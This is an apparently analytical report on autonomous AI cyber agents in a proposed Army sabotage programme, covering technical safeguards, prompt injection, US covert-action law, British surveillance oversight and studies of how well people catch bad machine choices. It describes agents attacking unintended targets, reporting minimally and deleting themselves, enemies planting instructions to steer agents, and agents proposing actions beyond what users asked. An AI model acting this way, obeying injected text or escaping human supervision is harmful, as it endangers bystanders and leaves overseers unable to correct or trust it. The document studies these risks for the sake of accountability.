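An expiry date is the simplest safeguard. Having agents delete themselves when they complete the mission isn't enough, since an agent may never find its target, and one copy may finish while others are still searching. A time limit covers these cases if every copy inherits it. A limit of three days would also reduce the damage from a change of policy. If the two governments agreed a ceasefire on the first day, the agents could break it for two more days, compared with months if they had no limit. A short limit makes the mission more likely to fail, which the Army would have to accept.

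People can also cap the number of copies. A cap of ten would stop the agent in the illustration before it reached 64 copies. But copies that cannot contact each other cannot keep a shared count, so each would need its own allowance, such as permission to make two more copies that are not allowed to copy themselves.

A list of permitted targets limits where the attack ends, but not which networks the agent crosses to get there. Hyrum Anderson, a co-founder of the AI security firm Abundant, told The Intercept, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He imagined an agent pursuing an adversary who is working from inside an American water utility, and taking down the utility on its way. Nobody would have approved an attack on the utility, because it is not on the target list.

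The Army could instead list the networks that the agent may enter, which would protect the utility if it was left off the list. However, an operator who already knew the whole route would have less need for an agent that finds its own, so the Army has a reason to keep the list broad. A list of forbidden networks is easier to write, but the agent would still have to recognise from inside a network that it belongs to a water utility.

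William Marcellino, who studies military uses of AI at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, doubts that agents can make such judgements. He argued that the military trusts a 19-year-old corporal with live ammunition partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to realise when he probably shouldn't do something. Marcellino said that current public AI technology lacks this knowledge.

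David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats. He founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, so his opposition to the programme is unsurprising. But recent incidents support his claim that AI systems have attacked unintended targets. In the months before the Army's plan came out, agents that nobody had told to attack anything breached the AI company Hugging Face and broke into Australian government computers.

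Testing beforehand can reduce these risks, but it gives weaker assurance than it did for Stuxnet, whose makers apparently practised on centrifuges of the same design. If an agent completes 300 test missions without entering a forbidden machine, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or about one failure a year at 100 missions a year. The calculation also assumes that the enemy's network resembles the test networks, and results can carry over poorly from one network to another. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which agents succeeded in emulated networks but failed, harmlessly, on live company networks, where they found nothing.

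The Army can also keep records without exposing the agent. Headquarters can hold a copy of the software, the test results, the triggers and the name of whoever approved the launch. These records would show who authorised the mission and what they knew about the agent's limits, but not what happened at the clinic. They would provide much of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires.

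### When the enemy writes the instructions

The controls described so far deal with mistakes, but an enemy may also mislead the agent. A language model takes in its orders and the material it reads as a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who controls that material can plant instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would be exposed to this if they use language models, as many AI agents do, because the enemy will control much of what they read.

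Dotterrer and colleagues call prompt injection the most important unsolved problem in securing advanced models. They cite a 2025 paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere defeated 12 recently published defences, with success rates above 90%. Newer models resist better, and in one internal test attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time, but an agent that makes thousands of copies of itself gives the enemy that many chances to succeed.

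They also recommend a rule of thumb, published by Meta, that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent is designed to have the last two, so it would satisfy the rule only if it had no access to private data. But even its list of targets is presumably secret.

The Army knows that agents can be vulnerable in this way. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that officials at an April exercise explored how to lure and manipulate an adversary's AI agents. An enemy could try the same on the Army's agents, perhaps steering one towards a hospital to embarrass the United States. As with MonsterMind, the enemy would then choose the target, and American officials would answer for the attack. An operator watching the agent might notice it change course, but one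 who receives a report every twelve hours probably wouldn't.

### What the command says about supervision now

On 12 October, four days after the team picked its bid, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, described a much more cautious approach. "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command had begun building a workforce of agents in April, for roles such as data engineering and network analysis. People watch, correct and retrain the agents, and each team of agents checks in with its human team daily.

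Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised. This is a good way to establish who is responsible in advance, since the board can see an agent's mistakes before deciding and its members can be asked later why they agreed.

Eubank's statement doesn't contradict the plan for ECHOTRIBBLE, because he was describing current work and the tool apparently doesn't exist yet. But his method would be hard to apply to an agent that reports as little as possible, since it can't check in daily and people can't correct work they don't see. The board could watch the agent on a practice network, where it has no need to hide, and then decide whether to trust it in a foreign one. However, the project page listed "minimal human oversight" as a requirement before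 anyone had built the agent or watched it work.

In August, Eubank had said that the command asks whether a risk is one "that a human should be answering" or one that an agent can answer. For the time being, he said, humans were responsible for all risk, and the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". DefenseScoop reported the remarks in *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Even if the command later lets agents handle some risks, the people who made that decision should still be accountable for them, because an agent cannot lose its rank or face a court martial.

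### A control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues use the term "control deficit" for the gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and what people have the means to control. They divide it into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Technical | Agents that work reliably in real networks and resist manipulation |
| Trust | Explanations that let operators understand and predict an agent |
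| Governance | Rules on who is responsible and how an agent complies with the law |
| Escalation | Ways to keep the same capabilities from strengthening adversaries |

In their account, the four problems reinforce each other. Operators don't trust agents whose failures they can't explain, so their organisations delay using the agents. Officials then lack the experience to write good rules. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the technology, which pressures everyone else to deploy agents before solving the technical problems.

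The paper gives its four authors' considered opinion, which they state is not the Army's. They met weekly for three months, reviewed the literature and drew on their own experience and that of unnamed experts. Some of their technical evidence is now dated. They argue that agents must become more consistent before they can carry out fully autonomous attacks on sophisticated adversaries, and cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex scored zero. If Dream's account of the Taiwan attack is right, agents have since come considerably closer to doing so.

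They still want the military to adopt agents without giving up the advantages. For offensive operations, they recommend teams in which people direct the mission and agents carry out much of the work. They also cite research suggesting that agents can sometimes follow the spirit of the laws of war without a human in the loop, and may avoid errors that people make under stress.

Part of their programme is for officials to learn from operational experience how to govern agents. ECHOTRIBBLE would make this harder because an agent that reports little and then deletes itself leaves officials little to learn from, and the Army could run a hundred missions and know only how many targets went offline.

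They also argue that military operators will need frontier models without the usual restrictions, perhaps in special versions supplied by AI companies. Claude sometimes refused orders, which such a model would be less likely to do. If the Army ran the model on its own machines, the company that supplied it would have no record of the model's work.

### Pressure to move quickly

The Army's plan fits current Pentagon policy. On 12 January 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, launched an AI Acceleration Strategy with seven flagship projects. One of them, Agent Network, develops agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force". The U.S. Army's article *Speed as a weapon* summarises the strategy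 as a directive to "eliminate bureaucratic blockers" and bring AI into every domain. A commander in a hurry could easily see an approval point as such a blocker.

Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said on the same panel as Eubank in October that the Army could not "shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", since bad actors might use it whatever rules the United States adopts. That is a fair argument for having capable agents, but it does not settle how often they should report.

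Limits set in peacetime may also loosen in a war. In an article on an Army wargame about AI-driven attacks on US military networks, Breaking Defense quotes a speaker as saying that in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". The speaker was discussing defence, but commanders would feel the same pressure when attacking, and a governance board would have less time to watch an agent before releasing it.

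Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the head of the White House's AI task force on 18 November. They asked for strong security standards for autonomous agents and faster deployment of defensive AI tools, as reported in *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The report on their letter concerns threats to American infrastructure and does not mention ECHOTRIBBLE. If the standards required agents to keep logs and report regularly, the Army would need an exemption for ECHOTRIBBLE.

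## Who must authorise and answer for a covert operation

A mission by ECHOTRIBBLE's agents might not count as covert action under American law, even though the agents are supposed to hide from the enemy and then delete themselves. Whether it counts affects who has to approve the mission and which members of Congress hear about it.

*Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for Congress, sets out the statute on covert action, section 3093 of Title 50 of the US Code. The statute defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the United States intends to keep its role hidden. It also applies when an agency uses software to do this.

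The statutory definition of covert action has exceptions. It excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, so implants that TURBINE used to copy files would normally fall outside it, though an implant that disabled a network might not. Traditional diplomacy and law enforcement are also exempt. The most important exception for automated sabotage is "traditional military activities", which the statute does not define.

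### A decision with the president's name on it

For most of the Cold War's first three decades, no statute required a president to tell Congress about covert operations. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) gives the example of President Eisenhower, who in 1953 authorised the CIA to organise the overthrow of Iran's elected government. In 1974, after press revelations about the agency, Congress barred spending on a covert action unless the president had issued a finding describing the operation and stating that it was important to national security.

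Congress later tightened the rules because presidents had kept operations secret from it. Jimmy Carter did not tell Congress beforehand about the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Ronald Reagan's administration did not tell it about a scheme to sell arms to Iran and pass the money to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua.

The president must now determine that a covert action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. This determination, called a finding, must name each agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must also disclose whether the plan involves outsiders not bound by US government rules. A finding cannot authorise anything that would break the Constitution or a federal statute. It must be in writing, although in an emergency the president may approve the action first and put the finding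 in writing within 48 hours.

The president must then notify the Senate and House intelligence committees. In "extraordinary circumstances", she may at first tell only the "Gang of Eight" (the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees), but she must explain why. After 180 days, she must either let every committee member see the finding or explain why access should stay limited.

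A finding therefore records who wanted the operation and which agencies ran it, facts that were hard to establish about the harbour campaign. But the Congressional Research Service's list of what a finding must contain does not include how software will select its targets.

### One operation on two paths

Suppose the United States wants to stop a foreign shipping line from carrying rockets to a militia. Software inside the line's booking system looks for suspicious bookings and picks one of four stored responses. It can delay the container, send it to the wrong port, cancel the booking or lock the clerk's account. It makes 100 selections a day. One night it sends a container of insulin to the wrong port because the exporter's name resembles one on its list.

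If the CIA runs this as a covert action, the president signs a finding. She would see the purpose, the agencies involved and presumably an account of the risks, and the committees would see roughly the same. None of them would learn of the insulin mistake unless somebody noticed it and thought it worth reporting.

A military commander could use the same software without a finding if the operation counted as a traditional military activity. A 1991 congressional report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes these activities as those under a US commander's direction and control, connected with hostilities that are under way or expected, where the American role "in the overall operation" is apparent or will be acknowledged. If American aircraft were openly bombing the militia, the shipping operation could stay secret and still count as part of that campaign. ECHOTRIBBLE is an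 Army programme, so its missions would probably not need a finding when they supported an acknowledged war.

Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, has its own rules for military cyber operations. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, a 2020 article by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes several of them as they then stood. Under section 394, the defence secretary was to conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized to do so". Section 395 required a report to the congressional defence committees within 48 hours for operations that were intended to have effects somewhere the United States was not already fighting and that had a medium or high probability of political retaliation, detection or collateral effects. Congress also required quarterly briefings on offensive and significant defensive cyber operations.

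Section 396 refers to the covert action statute when a cyber capability is part of a covert action. The Defense Department can also carry out covert actions, and when it does, it needs a finding, just as any other agency would.

The table follows the shipping operation down both paths.

| | Covert action | Traditional military activity |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The president, in a finding | A commander, within authority given from above |
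| Who hears in Congress | The intelligence committees, or at first the Gang of Eight | The defence committees |
| When they hear | Generally beforehand | Within 48 hours if it meets the risk test, otherwise at a quarterly briefing |
| Selections made by then | Generally none | About 200, or up to about 9,000 |
| When they would learn about the insulin | If the president's staff learned of it and judged it significant | If the commander's staff learned of it and included it |

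The commander is closer to the operation than the president and more likely to get a daily summary. He might read in it that the software diverted 23 containers, and he would probably think the day had gone well.

The boundary between the two paths is also disputed. DeVine reports that some lawyers consider the two sets of authorities "mutually supporting" and see no sharp line between them. Members of Congress have complained that the military overuses the label "operational preparation of the environment", a kind of traditional military activity, and so avoids the intelligence committees. An official who wants fewer questions beforehand has a reason to prefer the military label, and the software would work the same way under either label.

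The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not clearly fill the gap. In their introduction to the NATO volume *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) recount that the drafters of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, deliberately left out cyber capabilities because they were short of time and the subject was already complicated enough. The directive's 2023 version also excluded cyberspace capabilities. The directive can therefore cover a drone that chooses its own target but not a program that does the same on a network.

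### When a selection becomes a significant change

On the covert path, the president approves one programme, and the software then makes about 36,500 selections in its first year. She must also keep the committees informed. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means reporting any significant change to an approved finding, as well as developments that involve a significant risk of loss of life, an expansion of existing authorities, heavy spending, a risk to intelligence sources, or a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations.

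Delaying a five-thousandth container is obviously not a significant change. Diverting the insulin is harder to classify. If a hospital runs out because of the diversion, the operation has put lives at risk and the committees ought to be told. But the software matched a name on a booking, and perhaps nobody in Washington knows what was in the container.

Now suppose the smugglers switch to a shipping line from an allied country, and the software starts diverting that line's containers. Each diversion is as minor as before, but the United States is now secretly interfering with an ally's trade. The first such diversion should count as significant because of whom it affects, even if the container arrives only a day late and nobody complains.

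Changes to the software are easy to miss. An engineer might replace the list of names with a language model because the model catches more rockets. If the president relied on the list's predictability when she accepted the risks, replacing it is a significant change to what she approved. An official could still reasonably think there was nothing to report, because the aim, the agencies and the shipping line all stay the same.

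Small mistakes can also add up. If the software picks the wrong container 0.5% of the time, it makes about 180 such mistakes a year. Perhaps none of them would need reporting alone, but a president who had expected two or three a year would want to know about the total, and so would the committees. It is therefore often sensible to report a pattern, such as a new kind of victim or an error rate well above the one in the original briefing. Somebody has to read the logs regularly to find these patterns.

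The ban on retrospective approval makes this more pressing, because a finding cannot authorise any part of a covert action that has already happened. If the finding covers one shipping line and the software disrupts a railway, the president cannot authorise that disruption by signing a new finding the next morning. This gives the president's lawyers a reason to draft findings broadly. A finding that authorises the CIA to "disrupt the militia's supplies" would cover the railway, and probably the ally's ships too, so fewer of the software's choices would look like changes to the finding.

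The difficulty on the military path is deciding what counts as an operation. If each script selection counted as one, a commander might owe Congress up to 100 reports a day, more than anyone would read. He would presumably estimate the risk of collateral effects once for the whole campaign, before the software had chosen anything. If the agents reported as rarely as ECHOTRIBBLE's are meant to, he would have little reason to revise that estimate.

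### How legislatures lose influence

Deeks argues that autonomy in cyber operations will weaken legislatures that already have trouble controlling the use of force. She treats autonomy as a matter of degree, with a system being more autonomous when people cannot foresee the exact steps it will take. She worries that such systems could bring two countries into a conflict that neither government deliberately chose.

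Legislators may not know that a system exists or how the executive intends to use it. Congress spent months trying to see a classified policy on how the executive branch approves offensive cyber operations, and members might have as much trouble finding out how much people are involved in those operations. Congress at least has well-staffed committees, whereas Hungary's parliamentary defence committee had a budget of €4,000 in 2004.

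A briefing helps only if the people giving it understand the system. In 2013, the US director of national intelligence released documents showing that the NSA had broken court orders governing its bulk collection of telephone records. He blamed this largely on complicated technology and the lack of a shared understanding of it within the agency. As a result, officials had unintentionally misdescribed the programme to the supervising court. A program that chooses whom to attack would be harder to describe accurately to a committee than one that collects records, especially if it was trained by a method its own engineers cannot fully explain.

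Legislators also have few legal openings to intervene beforehand. The US executive holds that it needs Congress's prior approval only for operations on the scale of a war, judged largely by the number of troops and the danger they face. Cyber operations put hardly any soldiers at risk, so Deeks expects that they will almost never need approval. In Britain, a convention since 2011 gives the House of Commons a chance to debate sending troops into action, and members used it in 2013 to vote down strikes on Syria. That convention would not cover most highly autonomous cyber operations either.

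Once an operation is under way, it moves too fast for consultation. Two automated systems could exchange many attacks within a 48-hour reporting deadline, even though that is short for a government. Oversight afterwards is also harder because there is no war zone where reporters can talk to soldiers about what they saw.

Deeks acknowledges that some scholars think fears of escalation in cyberspace are exaggerated. They point out that escalation has rarely happened so far, perhaps because a government often lacks a suitable way to strike back when it wants to. She replies that autonomy may weaken these restraints. A system that finds weaknesses by itself could have a way to strike back sooner, and it may act before anyone can signal what its owner intends. Her argument is a forecast, and Stuxnet, which followed a fixed plan and led to no open war, gives it only modest support. Deeks is mainly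 worried about systems that respond to each other.

### Influence inside the executive

Foreign and justice ministries normally have a say in decisions that could start a conflict, but they have few people who understand these tools. Deeks expects influence to move towards the military, which builds and runs the tools. A diplomat might know that the ally's government would fall if the diversions became public, but she can raise this only if she knows the software might follow the smugglers onto the ally's ships.

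Deeks also sees an opportunity to involve more departments in the important decisions. Operators who make choices during a mission have a great deal of power over it, and they lose some of that power when software makes the choices. The important decisions then come earlier, when people write the rules, and officials from several departments can take part. In the shipping operation, the diplomat could have insisted at that stage that the software leave every allied line alone. She would have had no chance to do so at three in the morning, with the ally's container already selected.

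She therefore argues that legislatures should acquire more technical expertise and consider laws that limit how the executive develops and uses autonomous cyber tools. Within the executive, civilian policymakers and lawyers from several agencies should insist on helping to write the rules for using them. Legislatures could also require systems whose choices people can explain. She adds that transparent software might be easier to audit afterwards than a human decision-maker. That is plausible for the shipping operation's list of names, because an auditor could run it again on the same booking, while an official asked a year later why he diverted a container may have forgotten or may lie.

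One possible limit is in a 2018 law that allows the president and the defence secretary to authorise Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" when Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting a sustained campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. A system like MonsterMind would be hard to fit within the law because somebody has to establish that one of those four countries is responsible. But Deeks recognises that a president might claim a constitutional power to act without the law's authorisation, and that a fifth country could disguise its attack as coming from one of the four.

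### Is this just delegation?

Many officials would see nothing new in this. A president approves the purpose of a covert campaign and some of its methods, and officers in the field choose the rest, down to individual bribes and leaflets. Legislatures also approve categories of action. Sweden's parliament can pass a law setting out the grounds on which the government may send troops abroad, and the 2018 American law authorises responses to future attacks. These officials would consider a finding that lets software divert containers an ordinary delegation, and would think it absurd to ask the president to consider each container.

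This is right about the containers, and Deeks largely agrees, since she recommends more advance authorisation. The reply is even stronger for software with fixed rules, because a committee can examine those rules, unlike a field officer's thinking. Its staff could read the list of names and the four responses, and ask what happens when two exporters have similar names.

The comparison fits less well when a model makes the choices. A field officer who finds insulin in a container he was about to divert can see that nobody planned for this and call someone. The software may not detect anything unusual. An officer can also refuse, and a committee can summon him to explain himself. When a model makes the choice, the committee can summon the engineer, but she may not know why the model chose that container.

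An officer who diverts three containers a week and misjudges one in 200 will make a mistake less than once a year, and his superiors may hear about it before he makes another. At the same error rate, software that diverts 100 containers a day will make one every two days. Delegating to software therefore requires a narrower category and more frequent checks on the results than delegating to an officer. Neither measure requires the president to approve individual containers.

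### The British argument over surveillance

In Britain, the public debate about the intelligence agencies' use of AI is more about surveillance than sabotage, but a similar gap has appeared. On 3 November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of how the agencies use AI and how the law regulates it. The study found that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that there are serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main law on how the agencies and the police may obtain people's data.

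Privacy International's account of what the agencies do is less certain because the public cannot use freedom of information law to obtain their documents. The group relied instead on public statements, its knowledge of police forces and practice in other countries. It concluded that the agencies are "likely" using AI to map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets, but it admits that most of this is informed guesswork. Its legal criticism relies less on guesswork because the Act is public. The group argues that AI systems undermine safeguards designed for simpler tools because they can learn from and retain huge amounts of information and their reasoning is hard to follow. It wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

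A week later, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, defended the Act at a conference held by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, the independent body that oversees these powers. In *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, Jarvis (2026) said that the Act had "stood the test of time" and that the Commissioner, Lord Leveson, was "no rubber stamp". He said the Commissioner's inspectors constantly check whether public bodies, including his own department, the Home Office, have followed the rules. Their remit ranges from single requests for a subscriber's details to the duties that ministers place on telephone and internet companies. The Commissioner also publishes an annual report.

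Requests for communications data alone numbered more than 350,000 in 2025, or about 960 a day. Inspectors presumably can't study all of them closely, but they can at least pull any one of them from a file.

The Act also gives judges a role. According to SPYSCAPE's *Spy AI*, a minister authorises a warrant for bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of records mostly about people of no interest to the agencies, and a judicial commissioner approves it. In 2023, the Home Office proposed lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, supported the proposal with conditions. SPYSCAPE reports that the agencies' proposals would let them authorise themselves through a quicker process, without a judge's prior approval. Parliament amended the Act in 2024.

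Jarvis and Privacy International may both be largely right, because they are discussing different stages. Suppose a commissioner approves a warrant to hold a dataset of two million airline bookings. Software then ranks the passengers by how suspicious they look and puts a dentist from Leeds first. Nobody outside the agency approved that ranking. An inspector could find that the agency had a valid warrant and complied with it, and the dentist might still be under surveillance because he changes planes in Istanbul twice a year to visit his mother. To protect him, an inspector would need to examine the ranking software to find out why it put him first.

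### Why automation does not excuse a state

International law is simpler in one respect, because a state as a whole can be held responsible without anyone having to identify the person who made the choice. Deeks writes that no rule of international law expressly forbids autonomous cyber tools, and that states must make sure the ones they deploy comply with the ordinary rules. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, examines the law on the use of force, self-defence, sovereignty and intervention in another state's affairs. It similarly finds that autonomy raises no new core legal issues compared with other cyber operations.

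According to a 2019 paper by Liivoja and others, which Deeks quotes, a state breaks the prohibition on force if software it operates causes damage that amounts to a use of force, even if nobody foresaw the damage. If the damage is grave enough to be an armed attack, the victim may respond with force in self-defence. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, gave the example of an automatic counterattack that accidentally brings down an airliner. Sparrow might find no individual whom it would be fair to punish for that, but the state could still be held responsible.

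Whether a state is responsible is a separate question from whether anyone in it is personally guilty. The NATO volume that Liivoja and Väljataga edited has separate chapters on state responsibility, individual responsibility for war crimes and the responsibility of commanders.

Most harm from covert operations is also far less serious than a plane crash. Very few known cyber operations have done enough damage to count as a use of force, and diverting the insulin almost certainly would not count as one. The exporter's government could complain that the United States had violated its sovereignty, but lawyers disagree about how sovereignty applies to computer networks.

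The government could not complain without knowing whom to accuse, and it would face the same attribution problem as MonsterMind. Intent is also hard to establish. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, listed intent among the factors for deciding whether a cyber operation is a use of force, along with the attacker's identity, the target and the effects. The victim of an automated operation sees the effects of one selection, and may not be able to tell whether somebody wanted that result or the software chose badly while pursuing another aim. The insulin exporter may never even suspect a foreign government, since a container in the wrong port looks like a clerk's mistake.

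If the operation was a covert action, a document in Washington records its purpose and which agencies took part. That document would be strong evidence of which state was responsible, but the exporter has no way to see it.

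## Whether human supervisors catch a machine's bad choices

A clerk could have checked each diversion in the shipping operation before the software carried it out. Whether that would have saved the insulin depends on how often people notice a machine's bad choices. Psychologists were measuring this in simulated cockpits by the 1990s, and researchers have since tested army cadets and people who approve the actions of AI agents.

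### A cockpit aid that sometimes failed

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 students doing a simulated flight task, half with a computer aid and half without. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. The aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned the students who had the aid that it could be wrong, but told them the instruments were always right.

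Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed 65% of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

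The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. But those who said it let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the new errors are, because shutting down a healthy engine would outweigh pressing five more buttons on time.

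Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the professional pilots in a simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Adding a second crew member also made no significant difference, but that person had multiplication problems to solve as well, so the experiment did not test a dedicated checker. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of false instructions they obeyed from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it did not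 help them notice events that the aid missed.

### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,016 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

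People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

However, these figures measure how often people changed their minds, which is sensible when the advice is good. It is more useful to know how often the changes were right. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were right, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped these participants tell good advice from bad, as well as making people more cautious.

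In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI advice was wrong in the easier rounds, where anyone could check it against the picture, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The paper's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also count rounds with good advice.

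The cadets also changed their answers more often when the instructions said their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they said testing was still under way (4.6%). This made little difference to the civilians.

This is the most encouraging result for human oversight in these studies, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets had military training and better practice scores, knew more about AI, and took the test three years later. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, but Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training caused it.

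The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Only about half of the rounds should have contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The figure probably includes many people who kept an answer that was already right.

Supervisors can also be too suspicious of the machine. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

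### Approving an agent's next step

In the aircraft experiments, people formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, but someone who approves an AI agent's actions usually starts from the agent's proposal and may see little else.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject each action stopped about 60% of those seven. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions instead and stopped about 54%.

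A third group chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had put off most of these decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they tended to agree. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

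A proposed action may also be harmful because of an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

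In one experiment, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a bare description of the agent's next action. They approved 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done, and 24.2% when a display combined the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence.

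The additional facts clearly mattered most. It is uncertain whether assembling them helped further, because the range around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post announcing that software would take over most approvals in the company's coding agent, reports a far worse result. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

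The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a result that favours its product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command would not have destroyed anything of theirs. People protecting their own files might have paid more attention. But even if the true catch rate were two or three times as high, most dangerous commands would still have got through.

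Yan's participants did much better than the testers and slightly outperformed the automated reviewer. This may be because the participants were judging whether an action was part of a task they knew, while the testers had to recognise a dangerous technical command.

The share of cases that were bad also varied widely between the studies.

| Study | What people had to catch | Share of cases that were bad | Share caught |
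|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 50% | 45% with a bare prompt, 76% with assembled evidence |
| Yan | Actions beyond the user's request | 39% | 60% when approving each action |
| Skitka | Events the aid missed, and its false instructions | 12% | 59% of missed events, 35% of false instructions |
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One request per session | 14% |

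People generally caught a smaller share of bad cases when those cases were rarer. The tasks and participants also differed, so rarity may not be the cause, but it is a plausible one, because someone who has just approved 50 harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless. Bad selections are presumably also rare in a working covert operation, so its supervisors may not reach the high catch rates in the first two rows.

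### Approval as a habit

Outside experiments, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to proceed without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt did not make the command's effect clear. One prompt asked to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run. These reports cannot show how often review fails, because users whose review prevented damage would have had little to report.

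The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If 98% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98%.

### Eight bad choices or sixteen

Suppose the harbour campaign's software makes 1,000 selections and 20 of them (2%) are bad, like the accusation against the nurse. The rates here are all illustrative. A reviewer who catches 60% of the bad selections stops 12 and lets eight through. If her attention falls and she catches only 20%, she stops four and lets 16 through.

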